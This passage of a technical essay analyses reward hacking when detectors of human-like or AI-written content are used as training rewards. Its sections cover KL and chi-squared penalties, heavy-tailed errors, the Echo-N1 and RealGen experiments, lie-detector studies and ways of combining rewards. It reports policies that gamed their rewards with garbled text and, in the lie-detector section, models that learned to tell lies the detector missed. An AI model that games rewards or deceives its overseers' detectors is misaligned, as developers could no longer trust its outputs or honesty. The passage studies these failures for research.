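Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly, and more training data also helped. The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

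Gao and colleagues link the constants to different kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy makes the true gain smaller than the proxy's gain, but it can't by itself make quality fall. They attribute most of the fall, and so most of b, to outputs drifting away from the proxy's training texts. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length when answers are far too long, and detectors can fail in the same way.

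Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without a KL penalty. The penalty therefore worked like stopping the run early. At any given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found curves of the same general shape in methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, with no separate reward model. When GPT-4's preferences were used to measure quality, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the evidence is stronger for the rise and fall in quality than for the formula's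 logarithm.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap that the original work had left by asking how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible outputs follow a normal distribution. They prove that the gain grows like

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL. Beyond K ≈ log M, further movement can't bring a reliable gain, because the data contain no more information about which outputs are best. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by about 41 percent.

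They tested how the peak gain depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gain. Plain log M explained 99.0 percent, so the results hardly distinguish the two, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. They reweighted or selected outputs from a fixed model rather than training a policy. A detector learns from labelled texts rather than comparisons, so its developer can't get a usable number from log M. The result still suggests that collecting more data of the same kind would add only a little room for optimisation.

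Recent experiments on mathematical reasoning also find that the KL penalty delays the fall in accuracy but can limit gains. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model without a penalty until its accuracy on held-out competition problems peaked. They then resumed training from there, with penalties of different strengths for diverging from the peak model. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still fell, but later. With β at 1, it held steady but stopped improving. *PrAg-PO* (2026) likewise reports that a β of 0.04 delayed collapse but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method.

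These experiments rewarded correct answers, so the policy had no faulty proxy to exploit, and the decline is closer to overfitting. The KL penalty might work better or worse against a detector's errors, but Huang and colleagues' explanation applies to any reward. The penalty is large when the policy writes what the starting model would rarely write, but small when it stops writing most of what it used to write. If a policy puts all its output into a style that the starting model used one time in ten, the KL divergence is only log 10, or about 2.3. A policy that finds a single style the detector always passes can therefore drop all its other styles and incur only a fairly small penalty.

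Developers seem to have responded by weakening or removing the penalty. According to Huang and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with β = 0.001, and the widely used algorithm DAPO has no KL penalty at all. GX-Chen and colleagues observe that at β = 0.001 the optimum is effectively a single solution. A developer may accept this when the reward is based on checked answers, since the solution is at least correct. When a detector is the only reward, the single solution is whatever text the detector rates most human.

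### Errors with heavy tails

A strong enough KL penalty gives some protection. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can change by at most √(KL/2). If the KL stays below 0.02, mean quality can't fall by more than 0.1, but the mean human-likeness score can't rise by more than 0.1 either. A developer who wants a large change in style therefore has to give up this guarantee.

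*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that for some rewards, even a KL close to zero does not prevent reward hacking. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as the true value of an output plus an error, and ask how often very large errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

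Suppose the error is heavy-tailed and exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one output in a billion. A policy that produces them in one output in a thousand raises its average reward by more than 1, and the KL is only about 0.001 × log(1,000,000), or 0.014. A policy that produces errors above a million in one output in a million gains just as much, with a KL of about 0.00003. The average reward can grow without limit in this way while the KL shrinks towards zero. Nearly all outputs stay the same, so their average true value need not improve.

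This trick does not work when the error has a light tail. If the error exceeds t with probability exp(−t), producing errors above 1,000 in one of every thousand outputs raises the KL to almost 1, and seeking even larger errors doesn't reduce it.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true value grow indefinitely if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit.

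To find out which case applies in practice, they scored 16,000 outputs of a chat model with the Starling 7B reward model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of outputs would have produced a KL divergence of about 13, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so more exploitable ones may exist.

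A human-likeness score H lies between 0 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. A developer loses this protection by replacing the score with its log-odds, log(H / (1 − H)), which has no upper limit. An H of 0.99 gives 4.6, and an H of 0.999999 gives 13.8. The reward then keeps growing as the detector becomes more certain, even though the difference between 0.99 and 0.999999 may not reflect a meaningful difference in the writing.

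But a bound on the score is not enough to protect quality. In the three-kinds example, all the scores are below 1, yet mean quality still drops to 0.15 because the detector's error depends strongly on quality and is largest for the worst text. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains why the gold score fell in the 2022 experiments even though reward models appear to have light tails. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain the success of training on imperfect rewards.

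### A penalty that charges more for rare text

The KL penalty is weak against rare outputs because it charges for the logarithm of the increase in their probability. In the three-kinds example at β = 0.03, the broken text becomes about 9,400 times as likely as it was, but the logarithm of 9,400 is only 9.1. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence instead:

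χ² = average of (π(y) / π₀(y) − 1) over the policy's outputs.

Here the ratio itself counts, so the broken text would contribute about 9,400 rather than 9.1.

The proposal defines reward hacking more narrowly than usual. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward across the starting policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the starting policy. In one example, a traffic simulation uses average speed as the proxy for short journeys. Higher speeds go with shorter journeys under normal driving, but the optimised policy had its cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while everyone behind the blocking cars waited.

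Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ.

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has truly improved. The bound suggests maximising the proxy minus c × √χ², where c is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), so the penalty must be stronger when the correlation ρ is weaker.

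In the three-kinds example, ρ is 0.96 and c is about 0.053. The optimal policy then writes 99.7 percent good natural prose and 0.3 percent broken text, for a mean quality of 0.90. The KL penalty achieved 0.89 at its best setting, so the chi-squared penalty's main benefit is a larger margin for error. Under the KL penalty, broken text became as common as natural prose when β was set to about a third of its best value. The chi-squared penalty would have to be about 18 times weaker than recommended for that to happen.

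Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with a language model. A large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. Optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered the true reward from the starting policy's 16.37 to 9.16. With each penalty at its best strength, the true reward reached 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation across repeated KL runs, which was 0.27. The chi-squared penalty gave steadier results across runs and worked over a wider range of strengths.

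To set the strength by this rule, a developer has to estimate ρ from a sample of outputs that people have rated. In the example, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 90 percent chance of containing no broken text. Such a sample would contain only assistant prose and natural prose, so the estimated correlation would be 1 and the recommended penalty would be zero.

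## Experiments that put detectors in the reward

Zhang and colleagues got broken text like the invented example in the last section while training Echo-N1, a companion chatbot for Chinese users, to sound more human.

### Echo-N1: a chatbot rewarded for sounding human

They started from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on example conversations, some of which were written by pairs of annotators who chatted with each other for four or five days. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using one judge model to score empathy and another to score human-likeness. The human-likeness score was 1 if the judge assigned a higher probability to the label "human" than to "machine", and 0 otherwise. This yes-or-no format delayed reward hacking in the team's separate tests of empathy rewards.

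The first human-likeness judge was a general-purpose language model prompted to look for disjointed or fragmented phrases, exaggerated emotion, meaningless filler and sudden changes of tone. During training, the reward kept rising while the policy kept writing strange replies that the judge classified as human.

The paper's Appendix B prints an example, translated into English. The speaker begins by asking "Secular morality?" twice and says they understand none of it. In a long run of short phrases, the speaker then tells the listener that they are free, brave, fearless and a hero. The speaker calls morality only a shackle and ends with "you, my friend, you, my hero, you, my light, you, you, you".

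Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled this text human, with a confidence of 95 out of 100. In its explanation, it attributed the repetition to strong emotion and cited the breakdown at the end as evidence of a human author, saying that AI text is usually too neat. The prompt had listed fragmentation and exaggerated emotion as signs of AI writing, and the text has plenty of both, so listing a fault in the prompt did not ensure that the judge would penalize it.

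Zhang and colleagues collected such outputs as a set of hard cases. They then measured how often different judges gave the right label, both on these and on an ordinary test set:

| Judge | Ordinary test set | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge, sees only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% |
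| Trained judge, also sees the conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

Guessing on a balanced test set would be right about 50 percent of the time, so the prompted judges would have been little use as a reward. They were the leading models of 2025, and Desai and colleagues found that newer models do much better on documents. But a single chat reply gives a judge far less evidence than a document, so a developer would still need to test a newer model on chat replies before relying on it.

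### Why the judge with the better scores failed

The bottom two rows of the table describe judges that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves. One saw only the reply, and the other also saw the conversation. The reply-only judge caused what the paper calls "severe reward hacking", in which the policy learned to write natural-sounding sentences with little regard for logic. This happened even though that judge was about as accurate as the other on ordinary replies and far more accurate on the hard cases. Zhang and colleagues considered the judge that also saw the conversation the only viable one for training.

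The paper attributes the difference to context. A reply-only judge gives a reply the same score whatever the user has just written. If it scores "haha same, what a day" as human, the policy can earn the full reward by sending that line in answer to a joke, a question about train times or news of a death in the family. More training data would not correct this, because the judge's input doesn't include the user's message. An accuracy test can miss the problem if wording alone is enough to tell the human test replies from the model ones.

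To train the other judge, Zhang and colleagues took conversations between people and replaced the last reply with one from a language model. They also swapped the final user messages of two conversations, so that each fluent reply followed a message it didn't answer. Training on these examples should make the judge's output depend on whether the reply fits the message, so the all-purpose line would earn a reward after some messages but not others.

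This explains why the reply-only judge failed, but not how a judge that accepted more than two thirds of the hard cases could be usable. A likely reason is that the hard cases are outputs that fooled a different judge, the prompted model, in an earlier run. A high score on them shows that a new judge avoids the prompted model's errors, but a policy trained against the new judge will exploit that judge's own errors, which the set does not contain.

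An old loophole does harm only if training leads the policy to exploit it. A rant about secular morality earned a reward of 1 at most, the same as any sensible reply that passed. Outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, as the ratio formula in the last section shows. If many sensible replies already passed the conversation-aware judge, training was unlikely to replace them with rants. The hard-case set was probably small, since all the percentages in that column are consistent with a total of 96 texts, but a gap of 59 points is too large to be due to chance.

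Accuracy on a fixed set of texts, even a set of known tricks, is therefore a poor guide for choosing between judges. A developer who did a short training run with each candidate and read the outputs would have found the reply-only judge's weakness.

The usable judge's contribution is less clear. On the human-likeness part of CharacterEval, a public benchmark for role-playing chatbots, the original model scored 2.85, the fine-tuned model 3.08 and the final model 3.12, so most of the gain came before the judge entered the reward. On a private test of memory, common sense and consistency within a conversation, the score fell from 45.5 to 29.1 during fine-tuning, then rose to 34.6 during reinforcement learning. The rise is some evidence that the policy did not learn to ignore what users wrote. An evaluator model chose the final model's replies over the fine-tuned model's in 65.9 percent of comparisons,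 but the empathy reward may account for much of that.

### RealGen: rewarding images that detectors accept

Ye and colleagues built RealGen from FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, and a small language model that expands a user's short prompt into a detailed description. After fine-tuning both, they trained the language model with GRPO while keeping the generator fixed, and then trained the generator while keeping the language model fixed.

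The reward has three parts:

- Forensic-Chat, a language model that can read images, looks for visible flaws such as greasy skin, malformed faces and hands, or unnatural background blur. Its score is the probability it gives to the answer "real" rather than "fake".
- OmniAID looks for traces in the image's noise and frequency patterns. Its score is one minus the probability that the image is fake.
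- Long-CLIP measures how well the image matches the text, so that the policy can't gain realism by ignoring the prompt.

These scores have different scales. Before adding them up, Ye and colleagues normalise each one within the batch of images:

advantage of an image = sum over the three scores of (score − batch average) / batch standard deviation.

Suppose the scores in one batch have means of 0.40 for Forensic-Chat, 0.20 for OmniAID and 0.86 for alignment, with standard deviations of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.01. An image that scores 0.60, 0.30 and 0.85 is one standard deviation above the mean on both detectors and one below it on alignment. Its advantage is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so training makes it more likely even though it matches the prompt slightly worse than average.

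The formula has no weight λ for the developer to choose, but the spread of scores in each batch still determines how much each term counts. In this example, a loss of 0.01 in alignment cancels a gain of 0.20 from Forensic-Chat. If the alignment scores in the next batch are more spread out, the same loss will count for less. Two of the three terms also come from detectors, so an image that scores well on both can make up for some lost alignment.

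Another difficulty was that the detectors misjudged images made while training the generator. This type of image generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Reinforcement learning adds randomness to these steps to get varied samples, and often uses fewer steps to save time. The resulting images tend to be noisy and blurry, unlike anything in the detectors' training data. Ye and colleagues therefore ran the full denoising process before scoring and added randomness only to a few consecutive steps.

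The rewriter's learned patterns are easier to see because its output is text. It learned to add scenic detail and requests for "flaws and imperfections", and to append phrases such as "shot on iPhone".

To evaluate the result, Ye and colleagues collected 1,000 photographs with captions and generated images from the captions. They scored the images with the two detectors from the reward and with Effort, a detector that had played no part in training. GPT-5 served as a further detector. It also compared pairs of images, at least 3,000 for each model, and chose the one that looked more realistic. The table shows detector scores as average percentages for "real":

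| Measure | FLUX.1-dev | RealGen, no rewriting | RealGen, with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat (in the reward) | 40.9 | 70.6 | 80.8 |
| OmniAID (in the reward) | 21.3 | 37.9 | 47.2 |
| Effort (held out) | 14.9 | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5 as detector (held out) | 43.0 | 92.8 | 96.7 |
| Wins against real photographs, judged by GPT-5 (%) | 12.6 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| Match with the text (CLIP) | 86.3 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
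| PickScore (human preference) | 23.6 | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| HPSv2.1 (human preference) | 31.2 | 31.9 | 28.2 |
| HPSv3 (human preference) | 13.6 | 13.6 | 11.1 |

### How much of RealGen's improvement was real

Ye and colleagues conclude from the held-out scores that the policy learned realism in general rather than the quirks of two detectors. The middle column of the table partly supports this conclusion. Effort's score more than doubled, while the images matched their prompts as well as before and their preference scores did not fall. With PickScore or HPSv2.1 as the reward instead, Effort's score fell below the original model's, so the detector reward had an effect that ordinary preference training did not.

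A score of 31.7 means that Effort still gave the average RealGen image a 68 percent probability of being fake. Effort is also a weak guide to what viewers see. GPT-Image-1, a commercial generator, scored 75.6 with Forensic-Chat but only 5.7 with Effort. Like OmniAID, Effort examines fine traces in the image, so RealGen's higher score with it does not necessarily reflect a visible improvement. The detectors are also not wholly independent in origin, because Zhiyuan Yan co-wrote RealGen, Effort and Forensic-Chat.

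The win rate against real photographs does measure visible realism, but GPT-5 was the only judge. GPT-5 was also one of the two held-out detectors, so its errors can raise two rows of the table. It had some ability to judge realism at the start, when it preferred the photograph to the FLUX.1-dev image 87 percent of the time. A later win rate near 50 percent could mean that the images had become as realistic as photographs, or that the policy had moved to images GPT-5 can't judge well. The second explanation is less likely because training never used GPT-5's scores, but Forensic-Chat is also a language model that looks for visible flaws, and it may make similar mistakes.

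A comparison within the paper suggests that part of the gain is unrelated to detectors. The version trained on PickScore won 23.0 percent of its contests with real photographs, up from 12.6, even though its images were slightly easier for the Effort detector to recognise. General preference training therefore also makes GPT-5 more likely to prefer a model's images, which could account for about a third of RealGen's 31-point gain. Fine-tuning may also have contributed, since RealGen's training data came mainly from real images and the figures for FLUX.1-dev describe the model before any of this training.

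The drop in preference scores with prompt rewriting is harder to interpret. Preference models give higher scores to attractive pictures, and prompts rewritten to include imperfections will produce fewer of those. But Ye and colleagues recommend HPSv3 as a better measure of realism than its predecessors because its training data included real photographs, and the HPSv3 score also fell, from 13.6 to 11.1. Three separate models of human preference rated images from the version that did best with every detector lower than images from the untrained generator.

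RealGen also trained for only about 230 steps. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a different image generator for about 3,000 steps with several common rewards. With HPS, a preference score, the measurements began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. Under every reward they tried, including a combination of two, the policy produced deformed objects such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Steps in the two systems are not equivalent, but RealGen may well have stopped while its proxy and true quality were still rising together, so its results give little idea of what would happen in a longer run.

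Hong and colleagues' work also offers some support for detectors of visible flaws. They tested eight existing reward models on 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a deformity. The models preferred the image without the deformity between 39 and 68 percent of the time, while a language model with a prompt tuned on about 200 examples did so 80 percent of the time. When they added the language model to the HPS reward, the realism score on one benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

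Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), whose *PortraitGen* competes with RealGen, write that RealGen relieves oily skin but "struggles with structural distortions". Because competitors have an interest in finding fault, their agreement about the skin is more persuasive than their criticism.

Li and colleagues' own reward shows how difficult it is to aim a detector at a particular flaw. They trained a judge on 30,000 pairs, each with a real portrait and an image generated from its caption. In every pair, they labeled the generated image as the more artificial one without inspecting it. The judge reached 96.5 percent accuracy on skin oiliness, but it may have learned only to tell which image was generated. Unlike ordinary GRPO, their method includes a real photograph in each group, so the policy no longer learns only from its own samples.

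RealGen's main results all come from automated evaluation, and the human evaluation is in a supplement. On this evidence, RealGen probably does reduce oily skin in generated images. Showing that its images look as real as photographs would require blind comparisons by people, who should preferably also check hands and other structures.

### Lie detectors in preference training

Neither project systematically varied its detector's accuracy or the strength of the KL penalty, but two studies of lie detectors did. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) asked whether training with an imperfect lie detector makes a model honest or teaches it to lie undetected.

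The researchers built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

The lie detector was a simple classifier that read the internal activations of the original language model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it processed an answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5 percent of the data and used it to simulate how people would label the rest. They assumed that a cheap labeller prefers a convincing lie to the truth, and that an expensive labeller, who checks only the answers the detector flags, prefers the truth. They assigned a value of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a detected lie. These values determined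 how often the labeller preferred one answer to another, so an undetected lie beat the truth about 73 percent of the time, while a detected lie beat it about 12 percent of the time.

A reward model then learned from these preferences, and GRPO trained the policy to maximise the reward model's score. Other runs used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the pairs of answers without generating new answers.

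A policy that told ordinary lies would have done badly. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie is worth

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t,

which is less than the truth's value of 1 once t exceeds one third. With a detector that caught 57 percent of lies, the average lie was worth only 0.29. Yet the GRPO policy trained with that detector lied in 93 percent of its answers. It had learned to tell the kind of lie that the detector missed, and almost all its answers scored below the detector's threshold.

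### What led to honesty and what led to evasion

Detector accuracy made the largest difference. With GRPO and a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, 8 percent of the policy's answers were lies. When the detection rate fell below about 70 percent, more than 85 percent of its answers were lies. The change was abrupt, so a developer can't assume that a slightly worse detector will make the model only slightly less honest.

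The strength of the KL penalty, β, mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a detection rate of about 68 percent and β below 0.05, around 90 percent of answers were undetected lies. Raising β brought the share of lies down towards zero. At β = 0.001, the penalty was weak enough for the policy to collapse into a single style, and every answer used the same template, with the words "Initial reports suggest" near the start. With a detection rate of about 91 percent, β had much less effect. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model then had too few undetected lies to learn from.

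The third factor was exploration. DPO policies lied in fewer than 25 percent of answers at realistic detection rates, and in 15 percent with a detector that caught 82 percent of lies. GRPO samples eight answers to each question, so the policy can learn which lies the detector misses. DPO trains on one fixed pair per question, which makes it hard to learn which features of a lie helped it get past the detector.

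The policy lied more when the reward model was more accurate. Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model directly on the assigned values of 2, 1 and −1 rather than on noisy preferences. With this model, the policy lied about 90 percent of the time at a detection rate of 70 percent, and close to 25 percent of the time at 88 percent. The policy in the main runs was therefore honest partly because the ordinary reward model had not learned exactly what the detector missed.

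That raised a worry about larger models, which learn more from the same data. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They adjusted the penalty during each run to keep the KL divergence near 0.15 at every model size.

At a detection rate of 99 percent, undetected lies fell from 34 percent of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14 percent for the largest. These figures call for caution because Hollinsworth and colleagues counted lies with a more lenient threshold than the one used in training. In the earlier study, the same threshold caught only about 80 percent of ordinary lies. The downward trend was robust at detection rates of 80 percent and above, although the largest model had few runs.

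The worry was partly justified, because larger reward models learned the preference for undetected lies more accurately at detection rates of 80 percent or less. But larger models also lied less after the initial fine-tuning, and the KL limit kept the trained policies close to that starting point. In a statistical analysis, the starting model's honesty and the reward model's preference for undetected lies had effects of similar size in most settings.

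Honest policies could still develop odd wording habits. The smallest Qwen model began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", followed by a phrase such as "I must inform you". Many of these answers were true, so the policy seems to have learned wording that earned a high reward regardless of content.

### How far the parallel holds

The lie-detector experiments confirm that GRPO can train a policy to routinely produce the kind of output that the detector at first missed only occasionally. Some of the conditions that prevented this do not hold for AI-content detectors.

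Cundy and Gleave advise using detectors that catch more than 90 percent of lies, but this advice has no direct equivalent for AI-content detectors. A more accurate lie detector makes honesty the better strategy, because a model can choose to tell the truth, and the truthful answer usually passes the detector and is also what the developer wants. But everything a model writes is machine-made, so a perfect AI-content detector would give every output the same low score, and the policy would learn nothing from it. A developer needs a score that separates natural machine writing from unnatural machine writing, and accuracy about origin is little evidence that a detector can do this.

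The KL penalty kept the lie-detector policies honest because the starting model was mostly honest, but a strong penalty would hold a model that writes like a chatbot to that style. The penalty is more useful if the developer first fine-tunes the model on good human writing, so that it starts with some of the desired style. Echo-N1 followed this order, and most of its gain on CharacterEval came from the fine-tuning.

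In the lie-detector studies, the detector influenced only the labels. Echo-N1 and RealGen instead rewarded the policy directly with the detector's output, with no imperfect reward model in between to obscure the detector's errors. The result with the more accurate reward model suggests that this makes evasion easier. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work in which policies learned to evade a lie detector placed directly in the reward, unless the KL penalty was strong enough or the detector's penalty had a suitable weight.

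One variant in both studies comes closer to a detector reward, because it gives every flagged answer a value of −1 without an expert check. Cundy and Gleave saw signs that deception rose again at detection rates above 90 percent, where false alarms became common. They suspected that the false alarms revealed information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such rise in their larger tests. At those detection rates, the share of undetected lies was 10 to 20 percent, about the same as with expert checks.

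False alarms rose sharply when the detector was trained on a different kind of text from the kind it was applied to. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector on answers by leading commercial models and applied it to answers written by the model in training. For the 8-billion-parameter model at high detection rates, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers. A developer who uses an off-the-shelf AI-content detector is in a similar position, since the policy's text may differ from anything in the detector's training data even before reinforcement learning begins.

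DPO's resistance may carry over only partly, because it depended on pairs of answers that other models had written in advance. If a developer instead samples the pairs from the policy, uses the detector to pick the winners and repeats the process, the policy can again explore the detector's errors, though in larger and less frequent steps.

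## Tying the detector term to a measure of quality

A quality scorer in the reward can keep a policy from drifting into broken text, but only if it gives broken text a low score. In the earlier example with three kinds of text, the human-likeness score was the entire reward, and at β = 0.03, 94 percent of the outputs were broken text. Suppose the developer adds an accurate quality scorer with equal weight, so the reward is Q + H. Ordinary assistant prose then scores 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85, good natural prose scores 0.9 + 0.70 = 1.60, and broken text scores 0.1 + 0.99 = 1.09. The optimal policy now produces almost only good natural prose.

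The result reverses if the quality scorer wrongly gives the broken text 0.95. Broken text then earns 1.94, which is 0.34 more than natural prose. This difference multiplies its frequency relative to natural prose by exp(0.34/0.03), or about 84,000, so it goes from 999 times rarer than natural prose to about 84 times as common. It makes up about 99 percent of the outputs, more than it did without any quality scorer. The scorer doesn't have to be precise, since natural prose stays more common as long as the broken text gets less than about 0.82 for quality, but a large error on the texts that fool the detector is enough to ruin the run.

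Quality scorers do make such errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that adds new penalties during training as the policy finds ways to exploit a reward model. In a story-writing run, a penalty from step 10 covered dialogue that sounds dramatic but contradicts itself. By step 15, the penalties included one for garbled fragments, such as random non-English characters and malformed words mid-sentence.

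### Sums, products and gates

A developer can combine the two scores in a single reward in several ways:

- weighted sum: Q + λ × H
- product: Q × H
- gate: Q + λ × H if Q is at least q, and Q alone otherwise

In a weighted sum, a gain in one score can make up for a loss in the other. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, calls this the "additive trap", because the extra terms add reward even when the answer is wrong. If λ is large enough, worse text can get the higher total even when the quality scorer is accurate. In the example, natural prose scores 0.8 higher than broken text in quality but 0.29 lower in human-likeness, so broken text gets the higher total once λ exceeds about 3.5.

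Echo-N1's reward is a plain sum of its yes-or-no scores for empathy and human-likeness. A reply that sounds human but shows no empathy therefore gets the same total as an empathetic reply that sounds like a machine. RealGen's sum of normalised scores also allows a high score on one measure to offset a low score on another.

Research on a different problem, the tendency of trained models to write ever longer answers, provides evidence against adding the detector term to the quality reward. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) added a brevity term to the task reward. At every weight they tried, the policy quickly shortened its answers and did worse at the task. When they multiplied the task reward by a brevity factor instead, the task reward kept rising. After 800 steps, the model trained with the product scored 44.0 on a set of competition problems,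 using 8,760 tokens per answer. Ordinary GRPO training reached 41.0 with 12,885 tokens.

When the reward is the product of quality and human-likeness (H), the same increase in H raises the reward more for better texts. Raising H by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward of a text with a quality of 0.9, but only 0.01 if the quality is 0.1. GRPO can undo part of this protection because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If every output in a group has a quality of 0.1, training pushes towards human-likeness as hard as it would in a group of excellent outputs.

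When Zhang and colleagues trained Echo-N1's empathy judge, they multiplied a score for the right verdict, 0 or 1, by a score for the quality of the judge's reasoning. The judge's accuracy on held-out examples kept improving with this reward, but eventually fell when they rewarded the verdict alone. They didn't compare the product with a sum, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding the scores would have worked as well.

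A gate gives no reward for human-likeness unless the output passes the quality test. The next table applies all three formulas to the example, with λ = 1, q = 0.7 and β = 0.03. The last column gives the optimal share of broken text when the quality scorer wrongly rates that text 0.95.

| Reward | Assistant prose | Natural prose | Broken text, rated 0.1 | Broken text, rated 0.95 | Share of broken text if rated 0.95 |
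|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.85 | 1.60 | 1.09 | 1.94 | 99% |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 97% |
| Gate | 0.85 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 1.94 | 99% |

If the quality scorer is accurate, natural prose gets the highest reward under all three formulas. But for some prompts, the policy may never sample natural prose. The sum and the product would then reward broken text more than competent assistant prose, while the gate would not. None of the three helps if the quality scorer gives broken text a high score. One practitioner who rewarded a small model with a detector's score found that neither a weighted sum with a feedback model's score nor the minimum of the two prevented a collapse into short or nonsensical text.

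Gates have their own weakness, because the reward jumps at the threshold. With a threshold of q = 0.7, a text with a human-likeness of 0.7 earns 0.69 if its quality rating is 0.69 and 1.41 if the rating is 0.71. A tiny error in the quality rating can therefore double the reward. Li and colleagues note that a gate and a product are equivalent when quality is either right or wrong, but report that gates fail when quality is a continuous score.

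Gates can also go wrong when answers are either right or wrong. In the same comparison, a length penalty applied only to correct answers lowered the score on an easier set of mathematics problems from 87.2 to 60.5, which Li and colleagues attribute to a bias towards shallow reasoning. The product reached 88.7. A gate is therefore most suitable when the quality test has a natural pass mark, such as whether an email declines the discount, and the developer checks during the run that quality has not dropped.

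### A target with a self-adjusting weight

A weight λ that works at the start of a run may be too large later. At first the policy may need a strong push away from chatbot style, but once it writes naturally, the same push mainly rewards tricks. Constrained training replaces the fixed weight with a target T for human-likeness:

maximise average Q − β × KL, subject to average H ≥ T.

In practice, the policy trains on the reward Q + μ × H. The weight μ (mu) is called a Lagrange multiplier, and an update after each batch adjusts it:

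μ ← max(0, μ + η × (T − average H)).

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives this rule for GRPO. Suppose T is 0.6 and the step size η is 0.1. A batch with an average human-likeness of 0.2 raises μ by 0.04, and a later batch that averages 0.7 lowers it by 0.01. If the policy stays above the target long enough, μ reaches zero and only quality counts. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same principle to upper limits, with a multiplier that rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

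In the three-kinds example at β = 0.03, an accurate quality scorer alone brings the average human-likeness to 0.54. Raising it to a target of 0.6 takes a weight μ of only about 0.03 on human-likeness. At that weight, broken text would make up less than 1 percent of the outputs even if the quality scorer rated it 0.95.

A target that natural prose can't reach has the opposite effect. Natural prose scores 0.70, so the policy can average 0.8 only if at least 34 percent of its outputs are broken. Even with an accurate quality scorer, the multiplier μ would climb to about 3.4, at which point the policy would produce that many broken outputs. If μ keeps climbing, the target may be too high.

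Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, introduced constraints of this kind to counter over-optimisation in language models. They trained GPT-2, a small early model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and another measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. A separate evaluation score, averaged from other measures of wording and variety, served as a proxy for true quality.

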